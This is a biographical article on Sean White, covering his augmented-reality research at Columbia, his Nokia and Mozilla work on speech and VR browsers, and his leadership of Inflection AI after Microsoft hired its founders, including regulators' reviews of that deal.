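# Sean White: from augmented reality research and Mozilla to chief executive of Inflection AI

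## Early internet companies and augmented reality research at Columbia, to 2009

Sean White is an American computer scientist and executive who became chief executive of Inflection AI in March 2024, when two of the company's founders left for Microsoft. Inflection makes Pi, a conversational assistant built on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. White's academic work was in augmented reality (AR), which overlays computer graphics on a person's view of the physical world.

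White earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Stanford, then a master's in mechanical engineering and a doctorate in computer science at Columbia, according to *Sean White*, a biography from the Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that uses AI to study animal communication. He was chief technology officer of WhoWhere?, an online directory for finding people, and vice president of technology at Lycos, a search engine and web portal. He also founded and ran RecNet and was chief technology officer of NeoCarta Ventures. The dates are less certain than the titles. YesPress' *sean white*, an unsigned profile, gives 1992 for the Stanford bachelor's degree, 1998 for the Lycos post and 2004 for the Columbia master's.

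White's adviser at Columbia was Steven Feiner, who had been publishing on see-through head-worn displays since the early 1990s. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, sat on the dissertation committee. In the acknowledgements to his dissertation, *Interaction and Presentation Techniques for Situated Visualization*, White (2009) credits Winograd with introducing him to human-computer interaction and calls him "a role model for the ethical aspects of computer science". White came to situated visualization, which means displaying data in the physical place it describes, through his work with leaves.

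### An electronic field guide for plants

A botanist who finds an unfamiliar plant starts with memory and a paper guide. If those fail, the botanist turns to a voucher, a preserved specimen that serves as the reference for its species. Vouchers are fragile and unique, and they are kept in museums and herbaria, so the botanist has to travel to them or have them shipped. David Jacobs of the University of Maryland and Peter Belhumeur of Columbia thought their object-recognition techniques could shorten this process, and they took the idea to John Kress, then chief botanist at the Smithsonian Institution, according to *Leafsnap's creators to receive the 2011 Edward O. Wilson Pioneer Award*, from Maryland's computing institute, UMIACS.

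White's share of the project was the interface that botanists see and handle. Jacobs and his Maryland colleague Haibin Ling developed the algorithm that recognises leaves. The Smithsonian supplied the specimens, scanned images and botanists. In *Designing a Mobile User Interface for Automated Species Identification* (2007), White, Marino and Feiner describe their interface as "a small part of a large joint research project" and name more than a dozen other contributors.

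That interface, LeafView, first ran on a tablet computer. The botanist photographs a leaf, and the camera sends the picture wirelessly to the tablet. Within 6 to 11 seconds, the software separates the leaf from its background and shows the silhouette beside the photograph. It then compares the silhouette with those in its database, using the lengths of the shortest paths between points on the outline. About 35 to 40 seconds after the botanist takes the photograph, the tablet shows a ranked set of possible species. Ling and Jacobs's algorithm places the correct species in the top ten 98.5% of the time. The botanist chooses among the candidates, zooming in to see voucher scans and a text description, then presses a button to attach the chosen name to the sample, along with the location, the date and the collector's name.

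The team tested LeafView with Smithsonian botanists on Plummers Island, a small and heavily studied island in the Potomac. Showing the leaf's silhouette helped the botanists deal with the algorithm's failures, because they could see when a shadow had spoiled the outline and take the picture again. Some botanists photographed a series of leaves before looking at any results, which nobody had predicted and the early software could not handle, so White's group added a queue.

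At a Smithsonian staff exhibition in 2006, three botanists hesitated when they heard the phrase "plant identification system", then warmed to the same software once they understood it as a collection tool meant to assist them. White and his colleagues attributed the hesitation to a sense that a pure identification system would replace the expert. Three people are a small basis for a general rule, but Ted Shortliffe, a specialist in medical computing, told White that doctors had reacted the same way to automated diagnosis.

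Botanists complained about the tablet's bulk and the number of separate devices, so a later version ran on a much smaller hand-held computer with a built-in camera. Two botanists took it to a Maryland forest in the summer of 2008, in heat above 100 degrees Fahrenheit. By then the system held more than 90,000 voucher images and could match leaves from 245 woody species of the Baltimore and Washington region. After six months of use, botanists asked for a plain list of names, although White had expected them to like browsing this material as a mosaic of pictures.

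White states in the abstract of his dissertation that field experiments showed faster identification, but his evidence in the field chapter is the botanists' own comments, which are weaker evidence than a timed comparison with a paper guide would have been. *Feiner Declaration* (Feiner, 2010), a curriculum vitae filed in a patent case, lists a Best Note Award, a prize for short papers, for the LeafView paper at CHI 2007, the main conference on human-computer interaction. In 2009 the project became a laureate of the Tech Awards, later renamed Tech for Global Good, which honour technology that benefits humanity. Intel singled out LeafView's portable guide in a post about the awards gala, and the blog godutchbaby (2009) describes White demonstrating it there and credits him with the interface. Leafsnap, a plant-identification app for phones, followed, and its inventors won a biodiversity technology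 award in 2011.

### Moving the results off the screen

LeafView shows its matches on a screen, apart from the leaf, but White had already built prototypes that showed them next to it. White, Feiner and Kopylec (2006) based *Virtual Vouchers* on two collecting trips, where they watched botanists turn leaves over in their hands and hold them at different distances and angles. The botanists also needed their hands free to push through undergrowth. One of the two AR designs supported this handling of leaves, and the other kept the botanists' hands free.

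In the tangible design, the botanist wears a see-through display and lays the leaf on a clipboard. The matches appear beside the leaf as "virtual vouchers", digital specimens with their associated data. The botanist also holds a card printed with a pattern that a camera can track. When the card touches a match, the card takes on that specimen's appearance. Bringing the card closer enlarges the leaf, and flipping it shows another view, such as the whole plant. The hands-free design shows the matches in a row in front of the wearer's eyes. Turning the head moves along the row, and looking down zooms in. A button locks the image so that the wearer can look away and back.

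Four Smithsonian botanists, aged 28 to 55, tried both designs indoors, matching six leaves with each. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. They liked handling the specimens, and one preferred the AR versions to a hand-held screen because they "make it a part of you". One wanted to tap a specimen to dismiss it because he identified plants by ruling species out. Another expected to lose the cards in the field. They liked the speed of the hands-free version, but it became twitchy at high magnification.

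White concluded that the tangible version was faster than both the other version and LeafView for inspecting and comparing leaves. He based this on observation and the botanists' reports, so it reflects the impressions of four collaborators on the project. He said head-worn displays and tracking were still "too bulky and finicky for practical use", while botanists could already use LeafView in the field.

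### Gestures and menus in the laboratory

With the tangible design, users could not tell from the card itself that twirling it would change the picture. White therefore added visual hints, graphics that appear around the card and show how to move it. Seven participants tried seven kinds of hint for each of three gestures. The hints were text, a diagram, a "ghost" (a trail of semi-transparent copies of the card along the path of the movement), an animation, and three combinations of these. Participants ranked ghost with animation and ghost with text highest, and the differences in ranking were statistically significant (p = 0.01). Text alone failed for one participant, who did not know what a "reeling" motion was. The study could not establish which hint taught fastest, because participants who had learned a gesture from one hint already knew it when they tried the next.

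The largest of these laboratory experiments dealt with menus. In White's "shake menu", a person shakes a tracked card to make options appear around it, then picks one by moving the card towards it. White compared four ways of anchoring the menu. An object-referenced menu moves with the card, a display-referenced menu stays at a fixed place in the wearer's view even when the head turns, and a world-referenced menu stays at a fixed point in the room. The fourth arrangement, taken from earlier systems, places the menu on a separate clipboard.

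Thirteen people, twelve of them men, each completed four blocks of 80 selections, picking a coloured box on request. The object-referenced menu was neither the fastest nor the most accurate, though White had expected it to be both because the options would always be in a known place relative to the hand. The table gives the average results relative to the display-referenced menu. A wrong alignment means the card passed over an incorrect option before the final choice.

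| Menu anchored to | Extra time per selection | Extra wrong alignments per selection | Median preference (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | – | – | 1 |
| Card (object) | no significant difference | 0.12 | 3 |
| Clipboard | more than 3.8 seconds | 0.33 | 3 |
| Room (world) | more than 4.7 seconds | no significant difference | 4 |

According to White, a display-referenced menu gives the hand a steady target, while options that move with the card can line up with it by accident.

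In his abstract, White credits the display-referenced menu with greater speed and accuracy, which somewhat overstates the results. It was faster than the clipboard and the world-referenced menu, but not significantly faster than the object-referenced one. The evidence that it was more accurate than the object-referenced menu is also thin. Researchers normally tighten the threshold for significance when they make several comparisons at once, and this result (p < 0.014) just missed the standard corrected threshold of 0.0125. White counted it as significant under a more lenient correction. The task did not require participants to walk around, and some did not notice that the three menus were anchored differently. White thought movement would have made the differences clearer. In a follow-up application for arranging model planets, he used display-referenced menus but found that object-referenced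 ones were still useful, since people like to tilt a three-dimensional model before choosing it.

### SiteLens: reading the air on a city street

SiteLens applied the same ideas to a whole neighbourhood rather than a single leaf. White built it with Sarah Williams and Petia Morozov of Columbia's architecture and planning school, as part of a project on urban site visits. They tested it in Manhattanville, where the university planned to expand across 17 acres.

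Before design begins, an urban planner typically maps the site, then walks it, taking photographs and noting where people gather and how traffic flows. Back at the office, she adds the patterns she saw to the maps. But she cannot see carbon monoxide on the street, and when she later looks at a map of readings, she has to remember what stood at each point.

A SiteLens user holds up a small computer and looks at the street through its camera. Red spheres in the live picture mark where the team measured carbon monoxide. Green spheres show the Environmental Protection Agency's figure for the site, taken from a sensor elsewhere, so the user can compare it with the local readings. Census figures, which describe an area rather than a point, stay in a corner of the screen. Tilting the device parallel to the ground changes the view to a map. The team took its readings with portable sensors paired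 with satellite positioning and a dead-reckoning unit, which works out location from speed and direction of movement.

All of this depends on the spheres staying in the right place. A hand-held device is never quite still, and small errors in its estimate of its own position and direction make the graphics tremble or drift against the street behind them. White's stabilization method uses sensor fusion, which combines readings from more than one sensor to get a steadier estimate than any one of them would give. He paired it with a freeze function, which holds the view still so that the planner can work with the data without keeping the device on target.

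White evaluated SiteLens in two rounds with faculty and students from the architecture school. He reports that fusion and freezing made interaction more stable. Participants wanted to see readings as they collected them, instead of viewing data from an earlier visit. They also preferred carbon monoxide drawn as smoke rather than as spheres. This preference is harder to interpret, because White calls smoke the more concrete picture in one passage of the dissertation and the more abstract one in another.

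The main claim for SiteLens was that seeing data on the spot leads to new insight into a site. White writes of "evidence for new insights" in the abstract but calls the evidence anecdotal in his introduction. The second description is safer, because the participants came from the school that had helped develop the tool, and noticing something new on a street may not lead to a better plan. The evaluations support SiteLens as a workable way to look at measurements in place, but it would take a longer study to show whether it improves planning.

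In 2006, White and colleagues mentioned "situated visualization" only in passing, among their plans for future work. By 2009, White had set three conditions for it: the data relate to the physical surroundings, that relation determines what the person sees, and the display appears in those surroundings. He excluded an earlier AR display of Chinese dynasties in mid-air because the dynasties had nothing to do with the room. A display of similar species around a leaf qualifies because the species relate to what the leaf is, and a display of carbon monoxide readings on a street qualifies because the readings were taken there. White acknowledged that others had already built such displays and that his contribution was a common name and a framework for comparing them. Visualization researchers later adopted the term for ordinary screens as well as for AR.

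## Nokia, BrightSky Labs and Mozilla, 2010 to the early 2020s

After Columbia, White went to Nokia, then the world's largest maker of mobile phones, and founded its Interaction Ecologies Group. The group worked on wearable devices, AR and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors, connected to a network), according to Mozilla's *Welcome Sean White, Vice President of Technology Strategy* (2016). The Earth Species Project gives his title as head of New Mobile Forms and Experiences. His biographies do not date the job, but he was publishing with Nokia researchers by the spring of 2011. The patent database Trea lists a Nokia application in his name for collaborative AR displays, published in November 2012. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so this one probably reflects work from 2011 or earlier.

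### A ring that controls a phone

At Columbia, White had found head-worn displays too bulky for practical use. One of his Nokia projects started instead from something people already wear, a finger ring. *Nenya* (Ashbrook, Baudisch and White, 2011) describes a ring that lets the wearer operate a phone without taking it out or looking at it.

The ring is a magnet the size of a wedding band, with its poles on opposite sides. Twisting it changes the magnetic field around the hand. A sensor on a bracelet measures that field along three axes, 25 times a second, and sends the readings to the phone over Bluetooth, according to element14 Community's *Ring control for phones and devices*. Each position of the ring corresponds to a menu option, which might be to ask a caller to hold. The wearer chooses an option by sliding the ring along the finger, and can memorise the options, hear them through headphones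 or see them on a screen.

The researchers ran two user studies. Participants twisted the ring with their other hand in one and with the hand wearing it in the other. The abstract of *Nenya* reports that they could select from eight targets even without visual feedback. In the New Scientist article *Control Your Phone With a Magnetic Ring*, Aron calls the trials small and gives the accuracy as roughly 45 degrees, an eighth of a full turn. Using the ring with one hand was harder than using it with two.

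Aron also reports that the prototype's bracelet was bulky, that a strong magnet could damage credit cards, and that the system could issue unwanted commands when the wearer moved about. The unwanted commands are the most serious fault for a device meant to be worn all day. The studies support the narrower claim that people can aim a ring by feel.

### BrightSky Labs and the search for the best moment

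White's next company, BrightSky Labs, grew out of a residency at Greylock Partners, a venture capital firm. Mozilla calls him a technologist-in-residence there and says he assessed technology for possible investments and advised companies Greylock had backed. *Dr. Sean White*, a speaker biography from the design festival Semi Permanent, calls him an entrepreneur-in-residence. Some biographies call him BrightSky's founder and others its co-founder. Product Hunt's *10 app for Apple Watch* lists White as chief executive and chief technology officer, and Ann-Caryn Cleveland as co-founder and head of design.

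The company's product was an iPhone app called 10, for people who wanted to share a few seconds of the long videos they shot with action cameras and drones. The app connected to a GoPro camera or a DJI drone over its own wireless network. It picked out the likely best parts of a video, and the user chose among them, added music and posted the clip. It also suggested visual filters based on the user's location.

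With the Apple Watch version, users could pick some moments themselves by watching a live GoPro preview on the watch and tapping when something happened, according to the company's description on WatchAware, a directory of watch apps. The preview worked only while the app was also open on the phone. BrightSky's tools used machine learning, according to White's biographies, but the company's description does not include how the software judged which moments were good or how often users agreed.

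The app was available in 2015 or later, since the Apple Watch went on sale in April of that year. By April 2016 White had moved to Mozilla. His later biographies do not mention BrightSky being sold or closed, so it is unclear what happened to the company.

### Emerging technologies at Mozilla

Chris Beard, then chief executive of Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned maker of the Firefox browser, announced White's appointment on April 11, 2016. White joined as vice president of technology strategy, to advise on projects across the organisation and to look first at virtual reality (VR), AR and connected devices. VR replaces the wearer's view of the world with a computer-generated one. Two years later he was chief R&D officer, and he kept that post until he left. Some profiles from 2024 wrongly state that he was Mozilla's chief executive.

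White's division, Emerging Technologies, was Mozilla's attempt to prepare for a web that people would reach by means other than a screen and keyboard. In the abstract for a 2017 keynote at the View Source conference, he described the web as expanding to VR, AR, speech and the Internet of Things. Firefox gave Mozilla some influence over the web on computers, but Mozilla would have little influence over headsets and voice assistants that ran only their makers' software.

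Semi Permanent credits the division with many technologies, including the programming language Rust, the video format AV1 and Servo, an experimental browser engine (the part of a browser that turns a page's code into what the user sees). Rust reached version 1.0 in May 2015, almost a year before White joined, and Servo also predated his arrival. The speech and headset projects are easier to connect to him, because he announced them and they began or first shipped while he was there.

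### Open speech recognition

A few large companies controlled most speech recognition technology in 2017, and they had the recordings needed to train it. In July, White told The Verge (2017) that control over the technology "could end up in just a few hands". Mozilla was starting to ask volunteers to donate voice recordings to a collection called Common Voice. Another Mozilla project, DeepSpeech, was a free speech-to-text engine.

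DeepSpeech used a neural network that took in short slices of a recording and estimated which letters they contained. A separate language model then helped choose the most plausible words. Mozilla's researchers first trained the network on free and paid collections of speech, but found that these were not enough. They asked public broadcasters and university language departments for more recordings, which more than doubled the English training data, according to VentureBeat's *Mozilla winds down DeepSpeech development, announces grant program*. This search led to Common Voice.

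White announced the first release of both in a Mozilla post in November 2017. He gave DeepSpeech's word error rate as 6.5%, or about one error for every 15 words in the correct transcript, counting words that the engine got wrong, left out or added. He described this as close to what people achieve with the same recordings. These came from the "clean" test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, so the figure applies to clear voices reading prepared text and is a poor guide to performance in a noisy room.

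The first Common Voice release contained nearly 400,000 recordings, totaling 500 hours of speech. About 20,000 people had contributed to it, and anyone could download it. White called it the second largest public voice dataset in the world.

Besides competition, White argued for it on the grounds that existing services often failed to recognize speech in different accents and that many worked better for men than for women, because of biases in the data used to build them. He hoped that a large and varied group of volunteers would correct this. A large number of volunteers cannot correct it alone, because volunteers choose themselves, and White did not break the contributors down by accent or sex. He also did not discuss privacy in the post, although donors cannot easily withdraw a recording that anyone may download. He defended the project on the principle of openness, writing that "technology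 should be open and accessible to all, and that includes voice".

White had promised more languages for the first half of 2018. By February 2019, Common Voice covered 18 languages, with almost 1,400 hours of speech from more than 42,000 people, according to Mozilla's *Sharing our Common Voices* (2019). By then, Mozilla was describing it as the largest public-domain dataset of its kind.

DeepSpeech's developers cut its English model from 188 to 47 megabytes, and in December 2019 they ran it faster than real time on one core of a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer. This mattered for privacy because a device that can transcribe speech itself does not have to send the recording to a company's servers.

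White had presented the DeepSpeech engine and the Common Voice dataset together as an answer to the large companies, but Mozilla later wound down its development of DeepSpeech and offered grants to people who wanted to build on it. Common Voice continued, and in April 2021 the chipmaker Nvidia invested $1.5 million in it, according to Mozilla (2021).

### A browser for headsets

Mozilla's work on VR had begun in its regular browser, Firefox, which was the first to support WebVR, an open standard that lets a web page display a virtual scene in a headset. In 2017, White announced that Mozilla would turn on WebVR by default for Windows users who owned certain headsets. Those headsets needed a computer, but the next generation would work without one, so its owners would need a browser that ran on the headset itself.

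On April 3, 2018, White introduced Firefox Reality, a version of Firefox for headsets. "The future of mixed reality is about delivering experiences, not about building applications," he wrote in a post quoted in Fortune's *Mozilla's Latest Version of Firefox Is Made for VR* (2018). Mozilla used "mixed reality" to mean both VR and AR. A headset owner normally has to find, download and open a separate application for each virtual place. White wanted people to move between these places by following links, as they do on the web.

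Mozilla built the browser from existing Firefox technology, which already handled ordinary web pages, and planned to add improvements from Servo. The Servo team had joined the mixed reality team to try new ways of showing and handling three-dimensional pages, as Digital TV Europe's *Mozilla unveils Firefox Reality browser for VR and AR headsets* reports. Mozilla released the source code and early versions for developers the day it announced the browser.

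White again emphasised openness. WinBuzzer's *Firefox Reality Will Bring Mozilla's Browser to AR and VR* (2018) quotes him on Mozilla's mission to keep the internet "an open and accessible resource that puts people first". According to a Mozilla announcement excerpted in infoDOCKET's *Mozilla Foundation Introduces Sneak Peak of Firefox Reality* (2018), other browsers for stand-alone headsets already existed, but each was closed and tied to one platform. Mozilla argued that open code would let any manufacturer adopt its browser and let users see what the browser did.

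Mozilla released finished versions of Firefox Reality for three headset platforms later in 2018, then made a deal to put the browser on HTC's Vive devices. Mozilla's list of White's posts also includes an early preview of Hubs, a social experiment in mixed reality. By early 2022 Firefox Reality ran on headsets from Meta, HTC, Pico and Microsoft, as Mozilla had promised when it planned a browser for many platforms. In February of that year Mozilla said it would remove the browser from app stores within weeks, The Verge (2022) reported. Igalia, a software company that had long contributed to other browser engines, took over the code and released a successor, Wolvic.

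### When White left

It is unclear exactly when White left Mozilla. He was still chief R&D officer in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers interviewed him for a book on data visualization. They described him as holding the post "at the time of our interview", which suggests that he had left before the book came out in 2021. AWE, a VR and AR industry conference, still gave him the Mozilla title for its 2021 event, but organisers often reuse old profiles.

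It is also unclear what he did next. AWE's page for a talk he gave in May 2019 lists him twice, once under Mozilla and once under a company called Three Dog Labs. The page also lists his fellow speaker under a company founded in 2022, so AWE probably updated the affiliations after the talk. He may therefore have been at Three Dog Labs between Mozilla and Inflection.

### Looking back on augmented reality

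In *Reflections on Ubiquitous Visualization*, Vermeulen, Collins and colleagues (2021) interviewed White and three other researchers for about an hour each about how people would use data away from their desks. White's interview is his fullest account of what had become of his ideas from Columbia.

When asked what it would mean for visualization to be everywhere, White replied, "The pithy answer is: your glasses." Glasses are already in place, so the wearer doesn't have to take a phone out of a pocket. He wanted people "to lift up our heads" instead of looking down at their phones, though he conceded that the hardware had "a ways to go". He recalled that the Smithsonian botanists had put up with large AR glasses because they were useful, but his dissertation does not fully support this favorable account.

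He expected the first real uses in medicine and repair work, where people make decisions on the spot and some, such as surgeons, already wear glasses. A nurse drawing blood might see the patient's veins displayed on the arm. A mixed reality browser might gather instructions from the web for someone fixing a machine. He also warned against showing too much. He said that early Macintosh owners had hundreds of fonts and put them all on one flyer, and that mobile visualizations of the time reminded him of a fighter cockpit. He preferred slight hints, like those from a friend showing the way on an unfamiliar road.

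The other researchers were more doubtful about glasses. Wesley Willett of the University of Calgary had become less convinced by AR the longer he worked on it, and thought that small screens in the right places would do more in the near term. Niklas Elmqvist of the University of Maryland did not expect everyone to wear AR glasses. White said there was "some reasonable amount" of evidence that people learn better when they see data in its context. Willett found the qualitative examples persuasive but had seen few quantitative studies that tried to prove the benefit. The SiteLens evaluations in White's own work had produced anecdotes rather than measurements, which fits Willett's caution better than White's claim.

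White's case for the web holds up better. He complained that researchers could no longer use AR tools from five or ten years earlier because the systems they ran on had disappeared, and he argued that open-source web toolkits last longer. Elmqvist had reached a similar view after finding that the browser was the only layer all his devices shared. The end of Firefox Reality partly tested the argument. Mozilla gave up the product, but another company could continue developing the code because it was open source.

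### Boards and the XR Hall of Fame

White also taught a Stanford course on human-computer interaction in mixed and augmented reality while at Mozilla, and served on the steering committee of ISMAR, a leading academic conference on the subject. He later joined the board of the Earth Species Project. According to its biography of him, he has also worked as an adviser, investor and board member for start-ups and nonprofits.

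In 2024 AWE inducted him into its Hall of Fame for XR, a term that covers both VR and AR. In its entry, AWE honours him for bringing AR and VR to the web and calls him the inventor of situated visualization. It also credits him with creating, in 2007, the first mobile AR applications for identifying plants and visualizing air pollution. Both credits go further than White did in his dissertation, where he claimed the name and framework for situated visualization but not its invention. He shared the plant and air-quality projects with many colleagues.

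## Taking over Inflection AI and turning it to business customers, 2024 to 2025

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022, according to *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), by Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, was chief executive, and Simonyan was chief scientist. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an investor at Greylock, where White had once been in residence, sat on the board.

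Fortune reported that Suleyman first planned an AI "chief of staff" that would manage a person's work and private life. In May 2023 Inflection launched a more modest product called Pi, a free chatbot for conversation and friendly advice. The company promoted Pi's emotional intelligence (EQ), the ability to read a person's feelings and respond suitably. A month later Inflection raised $1.3 billion in a funding round led by Microsoft. It used Nvidia's chips to build what it called one of the largest computing clusters in the world. *Inflection-2*, the company's post about its second model, invited engineers to join as "we scale 100x from here".

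In early March 2024 the company released Inflection-2.5, which it said came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 while using 40% of the computing power for training. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) questioned that figure, saying he had not known that the computing power behind GPT-4 was public. Inflection's larger problem was commercial. Suleyman told Bloomberg that Pi had more than a million active users but that the company had not found an "effective business model", according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft appoints Inflection AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman to lead its consumer AI* (2024).

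### The Microsoft deal

Microsoft announced on March 19, 2024, that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan. It had offered jobs to Inflection's employees, and almost the whole team accepted. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist.

The CMA describes four agreements that accompanied the job offers. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of signing, so Inflection still owned its technology and could sell it to others. Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring in return for a second payment. Microsoft also increased its existing line of credit to Inflection and lifted restrictions on how the company could spend it. Lastly, Microsoft agreed that some of the engineers it had just hired would help Inflection keep its systems running for a transition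 period.

The CMA withheld the prices. Press reports put the total at about $650 million. *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, an analysis by the center-right think tank American Action Forum, divides this into $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the promise not to sue. The think tank adds that Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. In March 2024, The Information reported, citing a person briefed on the arrangement, that the licensing agreement would give investors back more than they had put in.

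Inflection had raised more than $1.5 billion, so $650 million could not have repaid everyone in full. Microsoft was itself the largest investor, and repaying only the others would have cost less, but the reports do not make clear who received what. The investors probably kept their shares, since Hoffman wrote that they would have "a good outcome today" and that he expected "good future upside".

White has always rejected the word "acquisition" for the Microsoft deal. "All Microsoft did is they licensed our code and our intellectual property," he said in a March 2025 Tech Brew interview, *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*. He added that Microsoft received none of the users' information. This matches Inflection's promise on the day of the deal to share no data with third parties without users' consent. Microsoft also told the CMA that it had no interest in Pi's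 user base because it had already built its own assistant, Copilot. The CMA did not publish the list of what the licence covered, so the only public evidence on user data is the two companies' statements. White's claim that Microsoft only licensed code and intellectual property is harder to accept, since Microsoft also hired nearly everyone who had written the code.

### What the regulators decided

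The CMA opened its formal inquiry on July 16, 2024, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). It had to decide whether the deal was a merger before it could assess whether the deal harmed competition.

Microsoft argued that it had obtained only "bare assets" of the kind any employer can gather on the open market. It said that employees had resigned and accepted offers individually, and that the deal did not depend on how many joined. It added that Inflection still owned Pi and would decide its future.

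The CMA disagreed, reasoning that AI models go out of date quickly, so the rights to a model soon lose their value without people who can keep developing it. A team with shared know-how could therefore count as a business, or part of one, even if the buyer took nothing else, and Microsoft also had the licence. The CMA concluded that the former Inflection team had continued at least its consumer work inside Microsoft, and that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting the same skills separately. White was right that nobody bought the company's shares, but the test under British merger law is what happens to a business's activities, and Microsoft had taken over a large part of Inflection's.

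The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal on September 4, 2024, because it thought Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter. Pi had a very small share of British visits to chatbots and, unlike many rivals, had failed to increase or keep its users. Competitors did not see Pi's emotional intelligence as a serious threat, and the CMA thought they could easily copy many of the features Inflection was developing if consumers came to value them.

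The CMA's findings about business customers were more awkward for White, who had by then spent almost six months refocusing Inflection on those customers. Inflection had said in March that people had asked "countless times" for access to Pi's conversational style. The CMA spoke to potential customers who had looked at Inflection's models before the deal, and none of them named a feature that made the models more attractive than those of established suppliers.

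The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened its own investigation by June 2024. Companies must normally notify US competition authorities before a large purchase of shares or assets. Hiring people and licensing technology does not usually require notice, but companies may not structure a deal to avoid the requirement. The FTC wanted to know whether Microsoft had done this, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Opens Antitrust Probe of Microsoft AI Deal*, and it demanded two years of documents from Microsoft and Inflection, Candid.Technology reported. Microsoft said it was confident it had met its legal obligations.

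By December 2024 only the FTC inquiry was still open. White said that the British, EU and German authorities had closed theirs, that Inflection was cooperating with the FTC, and that the agency "does not move quickly".

The FTC's investigation of the Inflection deal has no known outcome. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that it was "beginning to examine" such deals, as quoted in Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). In a letter to him the next month, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) mentioned the Inflection investigation but no result. Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that the FTC was still studying whether its legal tools were adequate, and that completed deals are difficult to undo. The Inflection deal would be particularly difficult, since by then the company's former staff had worked at Microsoft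 for more than two years.

### Hoffman's call

Hoffman recruited White, a longtime friend. Hoffman was then the only founder left at Inflection and also sat on Microsoft's board, and Fortune noted both roles on the day of the deal. White told Kali Hays of Fortune in December 2024 that he was not surprised to be discussing Inflection on the call with Hoffman, but was surprised that the company "was going to go through a significant leadership change" (Hays, 2024, *Inflection's CEO talks about rebuilding a startup*).

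One of Hays's sources described the company then as White and the chief legal officer staring at each other, and White did not dispute this. He compared the job to building a start-up "from zero to one", except that Inflection already had some of the technology, product and users that a new start-up lacks. It had a recent large model, a chatbot that by the company's own count millions of people used each week, and a licence agreement with one of the largest companies in the world. But it had very few people who understood how the model worked, which made the transition agreement important. "I cannot take credit for this amazing frontier model," White told Hays, adding that he now understood how to build it.

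White first had to hire a management team, and he announced three appointments in May 2024. Vibhu Mittal, who had worked on the first prototypes of Google Translate, became chief technology officer. Ted Shelton joined from the consulting firm Bain to become chief operating officer, and Ian McCarthy, who had built products at LinkedIn and Yahoo, took charge of product. White introduced them in a post titled *Redefining the Future of AI* and promised that many more people would join in the following days and weeks.

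White said he had picked some people he already "knew and trusted". When Doug Mandell became general counsel in February 2025, Inflection AI said he had previously worked with White, McCarthy and Shelton, and with Hoffman at LinkedIn. By then Hoffman was chairman, and the company described itself as "refounded" under White.

### Whether to keep Pi

In *The new Inflection* (2024), Inflection AI said it would turn to business customers and make "no immediate changes" to Pi. It also promised users continued access to "great AI experiences", which it could provide without Pi. Several news reports that drew on this statement on the day of the deal treated Pi as finished, although Inflection had not announced that it would end the product. SiliconANGLE wrote that Inflection was discontinuing Pi, and Fortune called it "soon-to-be-extinct".

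The reporters were wrong about the announcement, but White told Axios in August 2024 that Inflection had been thinking about taking Pi down in "certain areas or markets". Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* reports that until shortly before then, the company had considered phasing out the consumer version entirely. "Right now, I don't think we need to," White said.

White limited free use of Pi instead. Every reply from Pi takes time on a GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs AI models, and Inflection wanted to free some of that capacity while it built its business product. White said the limit would affect people who sent "many, many messages a minute" for hours at a time, and he expected it to save a meaningful amount of computing without affecting most users.

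On the same day, August 26, Inflection began letting users export their conversations with its chatbot. Users had good reason to want this, because Inflection had nearly closed the chatbot. They could keep the exported file, take it to another company's model or use it with Inflection's forthcoming business product. Inflection was also working with the Data Transfer Initiative, an organisation that promotes moving personal data between services, on a method that both hoped would become an industry standard.

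Four days after the announcement, Microsoft sent it to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) as further evidence that Inflection still controlled Pi's future. The CMA nevertheless found that there had been a merger.

As of December, White had no plans to end consumer access to Pi. He said Inflection still offered it free partly because the company learned from how people used it. He also saw Pi as part of Inflection's commitment as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public benefit as well as to its shareholders.

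### Selling to businesses

Inflection's first product for other companies was an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to Inflection's model and receive a reply. It was in testing by May 2024. White's team then held what he called "voice-of-the-customer" meetings and heard two requests repeatedly. Many companies wanted Pi's conversational style, adapted to their own organisation. Some, especially in regulated industries, also needed a system that never sent their data anywhere else.

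In October 2024 Inflection released Inflection 3.0 through a commercial API. It came in two versions, one tuned for conversation like Pi's and the other for following instructions precisely. The company also launched Inflection for Enterprise, a system that a business could run on its own machines or in a private cloud and train further on its own material. A wealth management firm, which White would not name, was using Inflection's technology in this way because client data could not leave its network.

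Private installation gave Inflection something to sell besides Pi's conversational style, which had not won over the potential customers who spoke to the CMA. But businesses could already run freely available models, such as Meta's Llama, on their own computers. Inflection later published a study with the analyst firm GAI Insights that found financial and strategic advantages in running models in-house, though Inflection had a commercial interest in that finding because it sells such systems.

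Intel was the only customer White would name in December 2024. It also supplied the Gaudi 3 chips that Inflection for Enterprise ran on, so it had its own interest in the product's success and is weaker evidence of demand than an unconnected customer would be. White told Hays that there were other customers and a "good, healthy pipeline", but that most were not ready for an announcement. In March 2025 he told Tech Brew that hundreds of people were paying to use the API but were just starting to experiment. He did not give revenue figures in either interview.

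### Three acquisitions

Inflection bought three companies in 2024, and each added something its conversational model needed to do office work. They included BoostKPI, which analysed business data, and Jelled.ai, which worked with email, accounting and other systems that organisations use. White told Tech Brew that access to such data was of little use if the software returned something like "a book report". He wanted a dialogue in which the user learned something or got a task done.

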